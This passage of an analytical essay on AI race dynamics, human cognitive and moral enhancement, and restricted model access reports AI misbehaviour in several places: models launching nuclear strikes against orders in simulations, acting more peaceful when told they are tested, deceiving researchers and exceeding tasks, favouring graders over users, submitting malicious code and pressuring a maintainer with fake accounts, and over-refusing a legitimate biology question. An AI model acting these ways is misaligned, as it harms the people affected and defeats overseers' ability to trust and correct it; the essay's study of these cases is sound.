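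The answers were also inconsistent. When asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An official who asked only once could be misled about what the model usually recommends.

A single question can't reproduce a crisis in which each threat provokes the next. That may explain much of the difference from Payne's results. Listing the possible answers also limits what a model can propose. Two of the models refused to cooperate on arms control about 70 percent of the time. But when the researchers let models reject all the listed options in a sample of questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so they couldn't determine whether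 AI is more warlike than the officials it would advise.

In simulations from a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, 12 AI models sometimes took catastrophic actions without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect a model's willingness to start a war as much as the facts of the crisis. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, varying the chance of success, public support, casualties and economic cost. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from about 21 to 7, and every model became less willing. The chance of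 success had the largest effect on 17 models' answers without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 models' answers when it was added. Real evaluations rarely tell models so directly that they are being tested, but models that recognise a test may appear more peaceful than they would be in use.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

Recent behaviour by AI companies provides evidence both for and against the race model. In September 2026, OpenAI gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as the company confirmed (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model reportedly failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

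eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run to strengthen its safeguards, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a test.

These decisions count against the most pessimistic version of the race model, in which a company with close rivals drops nearly all its precautions. But OpenAI gave up less by being cautious than it might seem. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, so it still had a new product to sell, and few customers want an agent that deceives them. A company can also learn from a model it doesn't sell.

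The wider competition has not slowed, and METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in pace. The companies say they need common limits. In *The AI policy window is open*, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI that it would slow or stop development when its safeguards were inadequate, but that individual laboratories' own work would not be enough. He called for international standards on when everyone should slow down. The race model predicts this position from a company that wants to be careful but fears being overtaken. The position is also convenient for OpenAI, which can support a general slowdown while continuing development until others agree to one.

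### Whether a lead makes the world safer

In the race model, a larger lead is always at least as safe as a smaller one, because the leader can take more precautions and still win. A company that is a year ahead could spend much of that year on testing, but it might not. By late 1944 American investigators had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb, yet the Manhattan Project continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds. The project had started as a race with Germany, but its leaders had other reasons to continue by the time they learned how far ahead they were.

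A large lead might also provoke an attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state close to dominating others through AI should expect them to sabotage its projects, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. The three writers hoped this threat would deter every state from seeking such dominance.

A follower gains by attacking if

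*q* × *p* × *D* > *C*

Here *q* is the chance that the leader will otherwise dominate the rival, *p* is the chance that an attack would prevent this, *D* is the harm of being dominated and *C* is the loss from attacking, including from retaliation. If *D* is 100, *C* is 30 and *p* is one half, attacking is the better option for the rival once *q* exceeds 60 percent. A growing lead can therefore, by raising *q*, cause a rival to attack when it would previously have waited.

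History provides more examples of strong states attacking weaker ones that were catching up. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China's first test in 1964 but decided against it. A leader in AI might be similarly tempted to sabotage a follower.

AI would also be a harder target than a reactor. Attackers can destroy a data centre, but copies of a model may survive elsewhere, and researchers will remember how they built it. Rivals would have to know when the leader was about to pull ahead, and a mistaken estimate could start a needless war. Attacking a human enhancement programme would make even less sense as an emergency measure, since its results would be decades away.

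The race model suggests when a larger lead is worth a higher risk of war. With an enmity of 1, doubling the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the chance of an AI disaster from 70 to 40 percent. The larger lead would have to add a 50 percent chance of catastrophic war to cancel that benefit. With an enmity of 0.3, the smaller lead already allows full precautions, so accepting any extra risk of war for a larger lead would not make an AI disaster less likely.

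Lower enmity helps with both dangers, because it lets the leader be more careful with the same lead and gives the follower less reason to attack. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging rival projects. A leader could also promise to share the benefits of its AI, but followers would have to believe it would keep the promise once it no longer needed their cooperation.

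## Whether judgement and morality rise with intelligence

Whether the leader of a race would keep a promise to share the benefits depends on character as well as ability. If more intelligent people also tend to be wiser and kinder, cognitive enhancement itself offers some protection against catastrophe. Otherwise, it gives people more power without making them wiser or kinder.

### The case for moral enhancement

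In their 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu argued that improving people's thinking is dangerous without moral enhancement, which means improving motives or moral judgement by education, drugs, genetics or other means. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, small groups and even individuals become able to harm millions of people, and cognitive enhancement would speed up this advance.
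3. Among billions of people, a few will want to cause such harm unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. No known method can improve people's morality that much, and none is likely to soon.
5. Faster scientific progress is therefore worse in one respect, until someone finds an effective moral enhancement and people use it.

They concluded that research on biological moral enhancement is urgent, and that there would be strong reasons to make a safe and effective enhancement compulsory. They think altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis and evolved in small groups whose members could hurt only their neighbours.

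In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the philosopher John Harris (2010) rejects the claim that doing harm is easier than doing good. Persson and Savulescu had supported this claim with the example of a gunman who killed 32 people within minutes. Harris responds with the example of Jasper Schuringa, an airline passenger who in December 2009 stopped a man from setting off a bomb on a flight carrying 290 people. He adds that a permanent protection, such as the eradication of smallpox, saves lives every year.

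Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that Schuringa could save those lives only because someone else had put them in danger. Such chances to save lives are rare, whereas any driver in a city could kill several people on any day. They compare a human life to a house of cards, which falls if anyone removes one card. They add that a single act might end all worthwhile life on Earth, but no single act could guarantee that it continues.

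They are right about single acts, but the house of cards is a poor model of a society with backups. Suppose a country needs 100 systems, such as water and electricity, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least one fails is about 10 percent. If every system has an independent backup that is just as reliable, the chance that at least one system fails along with its backup is about 0.01 percent. So how much easier it is to harm than to help depends partly on the protection people have built, and better thinking can help them build more.

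Harris also points out that wickedness is only one source of disaster. He quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have its global village idiots. Persson and Savulescu answer that they called moral enhancement necessary but never claimed it was sufficient. Their position is consistent, but if accidents cause most of the risk, moral enhancement would leave most of it in place. It might still prevent a few accidents, since a plant manager who cared more about strangers might check the valves twice.

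### Whether cognitive enhancement should wait

Elizabeth Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), argues that the case for moral enhancement undermines itself. Biological moral enhancement would require much new science, and cognitive enhancement is a way to get that science sooner. Slowing science down would therefore delay moral enhancement as well as the danger.

She also objects to a comparison in the 2008 paper between scientific progress and a lottery with a 1 percent chance of losing everything and a 2 percent chance of a small gain. She argues that the gain would be large for people who live with disease, disability or failing crops. Staying out of the lottery is also unsafe, because humanity may need cleverer scientists to survive dangers it already faces. Her example is climate change, which she thought people would almost certainly fail to solve without enhancement.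 That looks too strong, since solar panels and batteries have become cheap without it, and much of the remaining problem is political.

Harris stresses the people who would die during a delay. Suppose cognitive enhancement would save a million lives a year through better medicine. A 20-year delay would then result in 20 million more deaths, or 0.25 percent of the world's 8 billion people. On these invented figures, waiting would save lives overall only if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than 0.25 percentage points. Someone who also counts future generations would accept the wait for a much smaller reduction. Harris doubts that waiting would reduce the danger at all, because faster science could also bring vaccines against engineered diseases and ways to deflect asteroids.

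Persson and Savulescu deny wanting cognitive enhancement to wait. They favour using it and directing some of the resulting research towards moral enhancement. Their 2008 paper was less clear, because it also said that cognitive enhancement "would have to be accompanied by" a moral enhancement of everyone. In later work they speculated that technological progress has been bad overall since the invention of weapons that could end all worthwhile life, as long as people can't handle those weapons responsibly.

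If research on cognitive and moral enhancement goes ahead together, cognitive enhancement will probably succeed first. AI is already improving quickly, and a moral enhancement strong enough to matter may not exist for decades.

### Evidence that biological moral enhancement works

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, once looked like a promising moral enhancer. In an early experiment, people who had taken it were much more willing to leave an envelope of confidential information open, which the researchers treated as a sign of trust. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) repeated the experiment twice and found no significant effect. The results rule out a large effect but not a small one. *The Role of Oxytocin and Vasopressin in People with Borderline Personality Disorder* (2024) cites a pooled analysis in which oxytocin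 raised trust within a person's own group but had no effect on trust in outsiders. A drug with that effect would do little to prevent a war between groups.

Drugs that doctors prescribe for other reasons can also affect moral attitudes. Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues (2012) gave 36 white volunteers either a placebo or propranolol, a blood pressure drug. Propranolol removed an unconscious racial bias on a reaction-time test but didn't change the volunteers' stated views. *Normal Human Variation* (2013) discusses an experiment in which citalopram, an antidepressant, made people less willing to approve of killing one person to save several. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on which moral theory is right.

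Two studies from 2026 are more encouraging. Kappes, Cohn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond attention*, found that methylphenidate reduced dishonesty in healthy adults. The same stimulant made people's solutions to the knapsack puzzle worse, so a drug may improve conduct while harming thinking. *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior* reports that people made more altruistic choices when researchers used stimulation to synchronise activity in two brain regions. Both results come from laboratory tasks, which are very different from a decision to build a weapon.

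Evidence from outside the laboratory is strongest for people with attention deficit disorder. Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues (2012) followed more than 25,000 Swedish patients and found that men committed 32 percent less crime while they were taking medication. The researchers compared each patient with himself, so lasting differences between patients can't explain the result. But some patients may have taken their medication more regularly when their lives were calmer, which could explain part of the drop in crime.

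In Harris and Savulescu's *A Debate about Moral Enhancement* (2015), the transcript of a public discussion, Savulescu calls such medication partly a moral enhancer because it helps children control their impulses. Harris supports its use too, but values it more as a cognitive enhancer. Much of the crime it prevents is probably impulsive, whereas a mass killer has to plan patiently. A 32 percent fall is also far smaller than the 43-fold fall in willingness needed to offset a 15-point rise in everyone's IQ.

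Researchers would also have to know which feelings to change. Harris worries that a drug to increase empathy would make people rush to help someone who fell in front of them and forget those in greater need far away. A drug to reduce aggression might leave a mother unable to defend her child. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, finds no consensus on what features a desirable moral enhancement would have.

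### Is moral enhancement mostly cognitive?

Harris thinks the most reliable moral enhancements are education and general improvements in thinking. Racism, for example, usually rests on false beliefs about other groups, which people can learn to correct. Ian Deary and colleagues (2008) found some evidence for this in a study of about 7,000 British people born in 1970. Those who scored higher on intelligence tests at age 10 held less racist and more socially liberal views at 30. But the study measured stated attitudes, and clever people may just be better at giving acceptable answers.

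Persson and Savulescu accept that education weakens racism, but they cite the killings in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s as signs of how quickly hostility can return. They argue that being good takes motivation as well as knowledge, since people often do what they know is wrong.

Professional ethicists are a useful test of this because few people spend more time reasoning about right and wrong. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed American professors, and 60 percent of the ethicists said regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. The groups differed much less in whether they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, and overall the ethicists behaved no better than their colleagues. Moral reasoning seems to have changed their opinions much more than their conduct.

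Carter and Gordon argue in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that nobody can pursue cognitive enhancement without moral enhancement, or the reverse. They count an enhancement as cognitive only if it aims at cognitive flourishing, which includes understanding and wisdom as well as knowledge. They imagine a man, Derek, who has memorised vast numbers of sports statistics but can't hold a conversation or make sensible everyday decisions. Despite his knowledge, Derek isn't flourishing cognitively. If wisdom is also a moral good, a true cognitive enhancement should make people morally better too.

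This is a good reason to aim for more than a high test score, but it offers little reassurance about actual enhancements. A pill that improved memory but not wisdom would be just as dangerous whether or not philosophers called it a full cognitive enhancement. It is clearer that effective moral enhancement depends on thinking well. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, themselves say that it presupposes moral reasoning, so a kind person who reasons badly would still need to think better.

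### A plan to do both

Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, propose giving new cognitive enhancements at first only to scientists trying to develop moral ones. Psychologists would screen these scientists for signs that they might want to cause mass destruction. Once a safe and effective moral enhancement existed, anyone could have it, and those who accepted it could then have cognitive enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese oppose making moral enhancement compulsory because that would violate people's control over their own bodies, but they expect the prospect of cognitive enhancement to attract volunteers.

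Gordon and Ragonese think there is a negligible chance that a small, screened group would include a would-be mass killer. The American anthrax letters give reason to doubt this, since the man the FBI blamed was a scientist whom the army trusted with anthrax. Gordon and Ragonese concede that the enhancements could leak to the public, but they think this risk is smaller than the risk of having no moral enhancement.

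The plan is hard to apply to the enhancements that now matter most. Parents choose an embryo long before the child could agree to moral enhancement, and AI assistants are already in wide use. The plan might work better for a future brain implant that only a few hospitals could provide.

A voluntary scheme may also miss the people who most need to change, as an audience member in Belgrade objected. Savulescu has considered a more drastic answer in a thought experiment about a "God Machine". This computer would read everyone's thoughts and change the mind of anyone who intended to commit murder, without that person noticing. Savulescu thinks the loss of freedom might be worth it, because most people would never intend to kill anyone.

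Harris objects that people who can't choose wrongly aren't free, and that nobody would know how often the machine had interfered. He also doubts that such a machine would ever give up its power. This last point matters most for catastrophic risk, because a system that could rewrite anyone's intentions would be an ideal tool for a dictator. The machine might therefore replace the danger from lone killers with a much greater one.

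### The orthogonality thesis

Savulescu's machine combines vast intelligence with exactly the goals its inventor gave it. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A superintelligent machine's only final goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible. It could understand human morality perfectly and use that understanding only to predict how people would try to stop it.

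The thesis depends on defining intelligence as skill at finding ways to reach a goal. Some philosophers believe that anyone who fully understood a moral truth would want to act on it. Bostrom replies that even if they are right, a machine could be extremely good at reaching its goals without that understanding. The thesis has minor exceptions, since a very simple mind can't hold a complicated goal.

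The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how common each one is. Height and weight can also vary independently, yet tall people weigh more on average. Intelligence and kindness could be linked in the same way among humans. Studies have found that more intelligent people commit less violent crime on average, but have found no consistent link between intelligence and malevolent personality traits.

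Enhanced people would start with human motives, so they are very unlikely to behave like a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that would destroy everything else to make more paperclips. But ordinary human motives include ambition, revenge and loyalty to one's own side, which have caused wars throughout history.

Greater intelligence can also improve behaviour without improving anyone's goals, as it seems to have done among the brighter players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

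### Rule-breakers and unwise geniuses

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that the first people to use strong enhancement may be unusually willing to break rules. There are good reasons to be cautious about a new method, so those who go ahead will tend to be people who ignore them. Such parents might also be overconfident about technology and pass that attitude on to their children. A government that defied international pressure over enhancement might also defy limits on AI.

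The enhanced people might make things worse. As the cleverest people, they could come to trust their own judgement too much and stop listening to advice. If they formed a close community, they might all make the same mistake, and the public might defer to them. Persecution could make them resentful and reckless.

The problem with early users should shrink as a method becomes ordinary. IVF was controversial when the first baby was born in 1978, but more than ten million people have now been born through it, and people don't generally expect parents who use it to be rebels. The first few thousand enhanced people could still have a large influence if they reached important positions before the method spread.

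Benson-Tilsen also lists the possible objection that enhancement could raise IQ without raising wisdom. He imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. If the child also gained an adult's self-control, the change would do little immediate harm, but without that self-control the result would be disastrous.

Psychologists have found at least one part of good judgement that IQ tests largely miss. Keith Stanovich and colleagues (2013) reviewed research on myside bias, the habit of judging evidence by whether it supports what one already thinks, and found that the bias had very little relation to intelligence. Similarly, in forecasting tournaments, willingness to revise beliefs predicted success better than intelligence did. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay wished for a "WQ" test of wisdom, and thought wisdom might be easier to teach than other forms of intelligence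 but harder to raise with drugs or genetics.

Another commenter objected more directly, noting that almost none of the millions of people with an IQ above 145 work on AI risk, and gave the mathematician Terence Tao as an example. Ten years ago such people might never have thought about the subject, but that no longer explains their absence. The commenter concluded that strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them, may depend surprisingly little on intelligence. If so, enhancement would create new strategic problems faster than it helped people deal with them.

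The commenter first put the number of such people at 11 million, then lowered it to about 6 or 7 million after a reader questioned the estimate. By either estimate, high intelligence is far from enough. But assessing the objection requires comparing them with everyone else. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people worked on AI risk and 1,000 of them had an IQ above 145. About one in 7,000 very intelligent people would then work on the problem, compared with one in 900,000 other people, a difference of more than 100 times. However, very intelligent people are probably just as overrepresented among those building more powerful AI.

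Benson-Tilsen said he was still thinking this question through. He expected to conclude that amplification remains very valuable, but that it is also very important to shape other traits, through good parenting or perhaps genetics, and to give enhanced children a culture of good reasoning. He thereby concedes much of the point, because the benefits would depend on upbringing and institutions that IQ gains alone would not provide.

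### Values in AI systems

Developers of AI can change a system's values through training, but they can't be sure how far a change will extend to other situations. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing a temptation. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

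These results fit Harris's faith in moral education, since training models to reason about ethics generalized better than training them to give the right answers. But the results come from older models, and Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Training for ability can also change a model's aims. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers favoured another, then observed which it followed. Later versions sided with the grader more often. Such a model might behave well only when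 it expected to be graded.

The run included no safety training, so commercial models may differ. Later versions had also received more training of every kind, so it is hard to say whether greater ability contributed to the change. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for such shifts. A habit that earns reward in many tasks is reinforced more than one that works in only a few, and seeking reward works in every task. If this is right, the varied training that makes models broadly capable may also encourage them to please their graders.

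The clearest case of a machine doing something it knew was wrong comes from a July 2026 test by AISI. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, and says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

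AISI then replayed the scenario many times, as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when AISI asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Ignorance of right and wrong therefore can't be the whole explanation, and more moral knowledge would probably not have prevented the attack. The ethicists showed a similar but milder gap between opinion and conduct, though the causes may be quite different in a machine.

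Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, which suggests that misbehaviour need not grow with ability. But their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may appear only in tests. Developers can at least retrain a model that fails such a test, or decline to release it, whereas parents have no such option if they discover that their brilliant child is ruthless at 18.

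## Who is enhanced, and in what order

Nobody can undo a child's genetic enhancement, so it matters who is enhanced first and whether people or machines improve sooner. An enhancement could be open to everyone, go first to people who would use it to protect against disaster, or stay within a small group.

### Wide access for people

TsviBT wants human enhancement to be open to everyone. Most people don't want anyone to build AGI, but some try anyway. Societies usually handle such conflicts by having a large majority restrain a few dissenters. If only a few people had a powerful enhancement, dissenters might capture it and escape that restraint. The people who had it might also start to behave worse. If everyone had it, the majority would also get better at stopping dangerous projects.

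A small enhanced group could become very influential. If 1 percent of children gained 30 IQ points, they would make up about 54 percent of people with an IQ of at least 145 and 88 percent of those at 160 or above, assuming IQ follows a bell curve.

But wide access would strengthen the majority slowly. Even if parents enhanced every child born from next year on, no voter over 25 would be enhanced 25 years later. Wide access would also increase the number of capable attackers, and a lone attacker is harder for a majority to watch than a large company.

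Restricting enhancement to good people would avoid some of these problems, but Benson-Tilsen considers that mostly unworkable as well as unfair. Nobody can tell which embryos will become good people, and the same techniques would help parents protect their children from disease.

### Eugenics, coercion and inequality

In the early twentieth century, eugenicists tried to improve populations by controlling who had children. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials had labelled "feebleminded". They had said the same of her baby daughter, who later made her school's honour roll. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 and later murdered disabled people.

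Officials justified these programmes by claiming that they benefited society. Someone could likewise misuse the argument that humanity needs geniuses to survive AI. TsviBT therefore wants to keep his own motive, reducing the risk from AI, separate from parents' reasons for using the technology. He opposes pressuring anyone to have children, or paying certain kinds of people to have or not have them. A commenter replied that TsviBT would not be in charge of the technology once it existed. Voters would decide how to use it in democracies, and "a handful of scumbags" would decide in dictatorships.

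Another commenter feared that dictatorships would impose useful traits on their citizens and that democracies would feel forced to follow. Benson-Tilsen points out that governments could already force people to use IVF and genetic testing, but he knows of none that does. He admits the temptation would grow as the methods became more powerful. He suggests international rules against forcing people to have children or imposing personality traits, and opposes any work on a genetic score for obedience. Even without a law, parents could feel pressure to use these methods, because refusing might leave their child at a disadvantage.

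The first users would probably be rich. Benson-Tilsen expects laboratory-made eggs to make the technology cheaper than IVF is now, but the benefits would still be unequal as long as genetic scores work best for people of European ancestry. Public funding would also be hard to win. He estimates that about 45 percent of the public supports using such technology to prevent disease, and only 30 percent supports using it to raise intelligence.

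Inequality between countries could be more dangerous. The commenter who doubted Benson-Tilsen's influence predicted that if Bulgarians embraced enhancement and Romanians banned it, Bulgarians would come to treat Romanians as inferior. Benson-Tilsen replied that enhanced children would vary so much that no clear line would separate them from others. That is a good answer for a gain of 6 IQ points, since a randomly chosen enhanced child would outscore a randomly chosen unenhanced one only 61 percent of the time. It is weakest for the large enhancements he hopes for, since a gain of 30 points would raise that figure to 92 percent.

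### Defenders first

AI companies have tried giving their most dangerous tools to defenders before anyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

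Companies can't always tell from a request whether someone is a defender. A programmer who wants to repair a program and a thief who wants to break into it might both ask an AI to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a scheme that considers users' identity and trustworthiness as well as their requests. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, OpenAI later extended the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and released a model that refuses fewer legitimate security requests.

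Similar arrangements exist in biology. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced access to a specialised biology model for vetted developers and American government partners. The nonprofit SecureBio tests models with 542 questions in three groups. It thinks models should refuse the most dangerous group, answer the second only for verified researchers and answer the third, harmless group for everyone. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that the share of harmless questions one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 percent to 57 percent in early November.

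Such refusals can burden honest researchers more than attackers. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a question about removing human DNA from patients' samples to make microbes easier to detect. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer it. An expert scored answers from two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model, at 85 percent and one from Claude Opus 5 at 75 percent.

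In June 2026 the American government went further and tried to limit access to a few users. Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with an order that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government let a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers use one of them, Mythos 5. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved, but said this should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

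Keeping access this narrow makes misuse less likely, but it also excludes many defenders and gives a government or company more power over everyone else. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) points out that even a vaccine can become a weapon if its owner denies it to another group. An AI that finds security flaws is easier to turn into a weapon, because its owner can attack the systems of people who can't use it to protect themselves.

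### Why a head start shrinks

Early access helps defenders only until attackers have something similar. Suppose defenders find 10,000 flaws and fix 1,000 a month. They would need a ten-month lead to fix them all, and a five-month lead would leave half unfixed. Anthropic reports that checking, disclosing and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them, so defenders may need more help with repairs than with searching.

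In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that a Chinese developer had already produced one, months earlier than expected. The gap is wider on hacking alone, where AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones, less than in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at 6 to 7 months in October.

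Security fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI used an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, to study fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Defenders therefore have to deliver a fix soon after they publish it.

Adding defenders speeds up repairs but gives attackers more organisations to target. If each organisation has an independent 1 percent chance of letting an attacker use the model, the chance that at least one does so is 39 percent with 50 organisations and 87 percent with 200. A company can cut off a stolen account if it notices the theft, but it can't recall weights it has published.

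The Chinese company Moonshot tried to make an open-weight model safer by removing cyberattack material from its training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with the material solved 90.5 percent of tasks that involved exploiting real software flaws. The released version failed twice as often but still solved 81 percent, far more than its predecessor's 33.3 percent. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also an open model, scored 85.7 percent, so an attacker could use that instead. Removing such material would protect people much better if every developer of capable open models did it.

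Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. His point is strongest for organisations with old equipment and few security staff, which may need someone else to fix their systems.

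### People first or machines first

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop AGI development while enhanced people grow up and work on alignment. One reason to enhance people first, according to *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, is that people have some chance of recognising which other people are kind but can't yet look inside a machine and check its motives.

In his comment on Benson-Tilsen's 2026 post, Zucco proposes the reverse. Researchers would first build a safe, aligned AI, then use it to develop human enhancement faster and more safely than people could alone. This order makes sense if today's researchers, with help from AI, can solve alignment, but otherwise they will never reach the enhancement step.

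A compromise would be to use today's AI to speed up enhancement research without building superintelligence first. AI could help design experiments and analyse genomes, but enhanced children would still take just as long to grow up.

### The timing

Zucco mainly objects that an enhanced child would need 20 to 25 years to become a researcher. Benson-Tilsen says 15 to 20, noting that John von Neumann was contributing to mathematics by about 20. The method would also have to be developed first, and Benson-Tilsen guesses that strong genetic enhancement could be technically possible in 5 to 10 years with funding of $200 million to $1 billion. Another commenter guesses that enhancement would take about 50 years, because a lightly enhanced generation would have to grow up safely before anyone tried larger changes.

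| Method | When parents could use it | When the children could do research |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection, as sold today | Now | 2046–2051 |
| Strong genetic enhancement with generous funding | 2031–2036 | 2051–2061 |
| Strong enhancement after a cautious first generation | After that generation grows up | About 2076 |

AGI could easily arrive before any of these dates. The commenter who gave the 50-year guess expects AGI in 5 to 20 years and superintelligence 1 to 10 years later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* treats full automation of AI research by the end of 2045 as a long timeline, but even the first children in the table would only just be reaching adulthood by then. Benson-Tilsen thinks it is unreasonable to be more than 80 percent sure that AGI will come within 15 years. But AI progress has recently tended to come sooner than forecasters expected,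 which is a reason not to count on a long wait.

Benson-Tilsen replies that enhancement doesn't have to arrive before the most likely date of AGI to be useful. If a plan that would prevent catastrophe finishes *n* years sooner, the risk falls by roughly

*f* × *n*

where *f* is the yearly chance of an AGI catastrophe around the time the plan would finish. His example is bringing enhancement forward from 50 years away to 40. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, there is a 12.9 percent chance that it hasn't arrived after 40 years and a 7.7 percent chance after 50. If the enhanced people then had a one in five chance of preventing a catastrophe, starting ten years sooner would reduce the risk by about one percentage point, which is roughly the benefit he claims.

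His fuller model, in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), assumes that enhanced people make no progress on alignment for the first 20 years after the method exists. They then work through ten steps that take two years each on average. The chance that they finish before AGI arrives is

(1 − *p*)^(*s* + 20) × (0.5 ÷ (0.5 − ln(1 − *p*)))^10

Here *p* is the yearly chance of AGI and *s* is the number of years until the method exists. The first factor is the chance that AGI doesn't arrive while the children grow up, and the second is the chance that it doesn't arrive during their research.

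| Yearly chance of AGI | Method ready in 5 years | Method ready in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 5% | 10.4% | 8.1% |
| 1% | 63.7% | 60.6% |

At 5 percent a year, having the method five years sooner improves the odds by about 2.3 percentage points, a large benefit if the alternative is extinction. At 20 percent a year, it barely improves them. Benson-Tilsen's reply therefore depends on a substantial chance that AGI is decades away, which is harder to believe now than when he published the model in 2022. The model also assumes that enhanced people will solve alignment if they have enough time. He has since become pessimistic about that, but thinks they might find another way to make the world safe.

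### Faster methods for adults

A method that worked on adults would avoid the 20-year wait for genetically enhanced children to grow up. In Benson-Tilsen's model, if AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, an adult method ready in five years would raise the chance of finishing in time from 10.4 to 29 percent. An adult method that took 20 years longer to develop than the genetic method would do as well as the genetic one.

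Adults could also consent for themselves, and an institution could choose people who had already shown good judgement and character. This would answer some objections about coercion, but not those about inequality.

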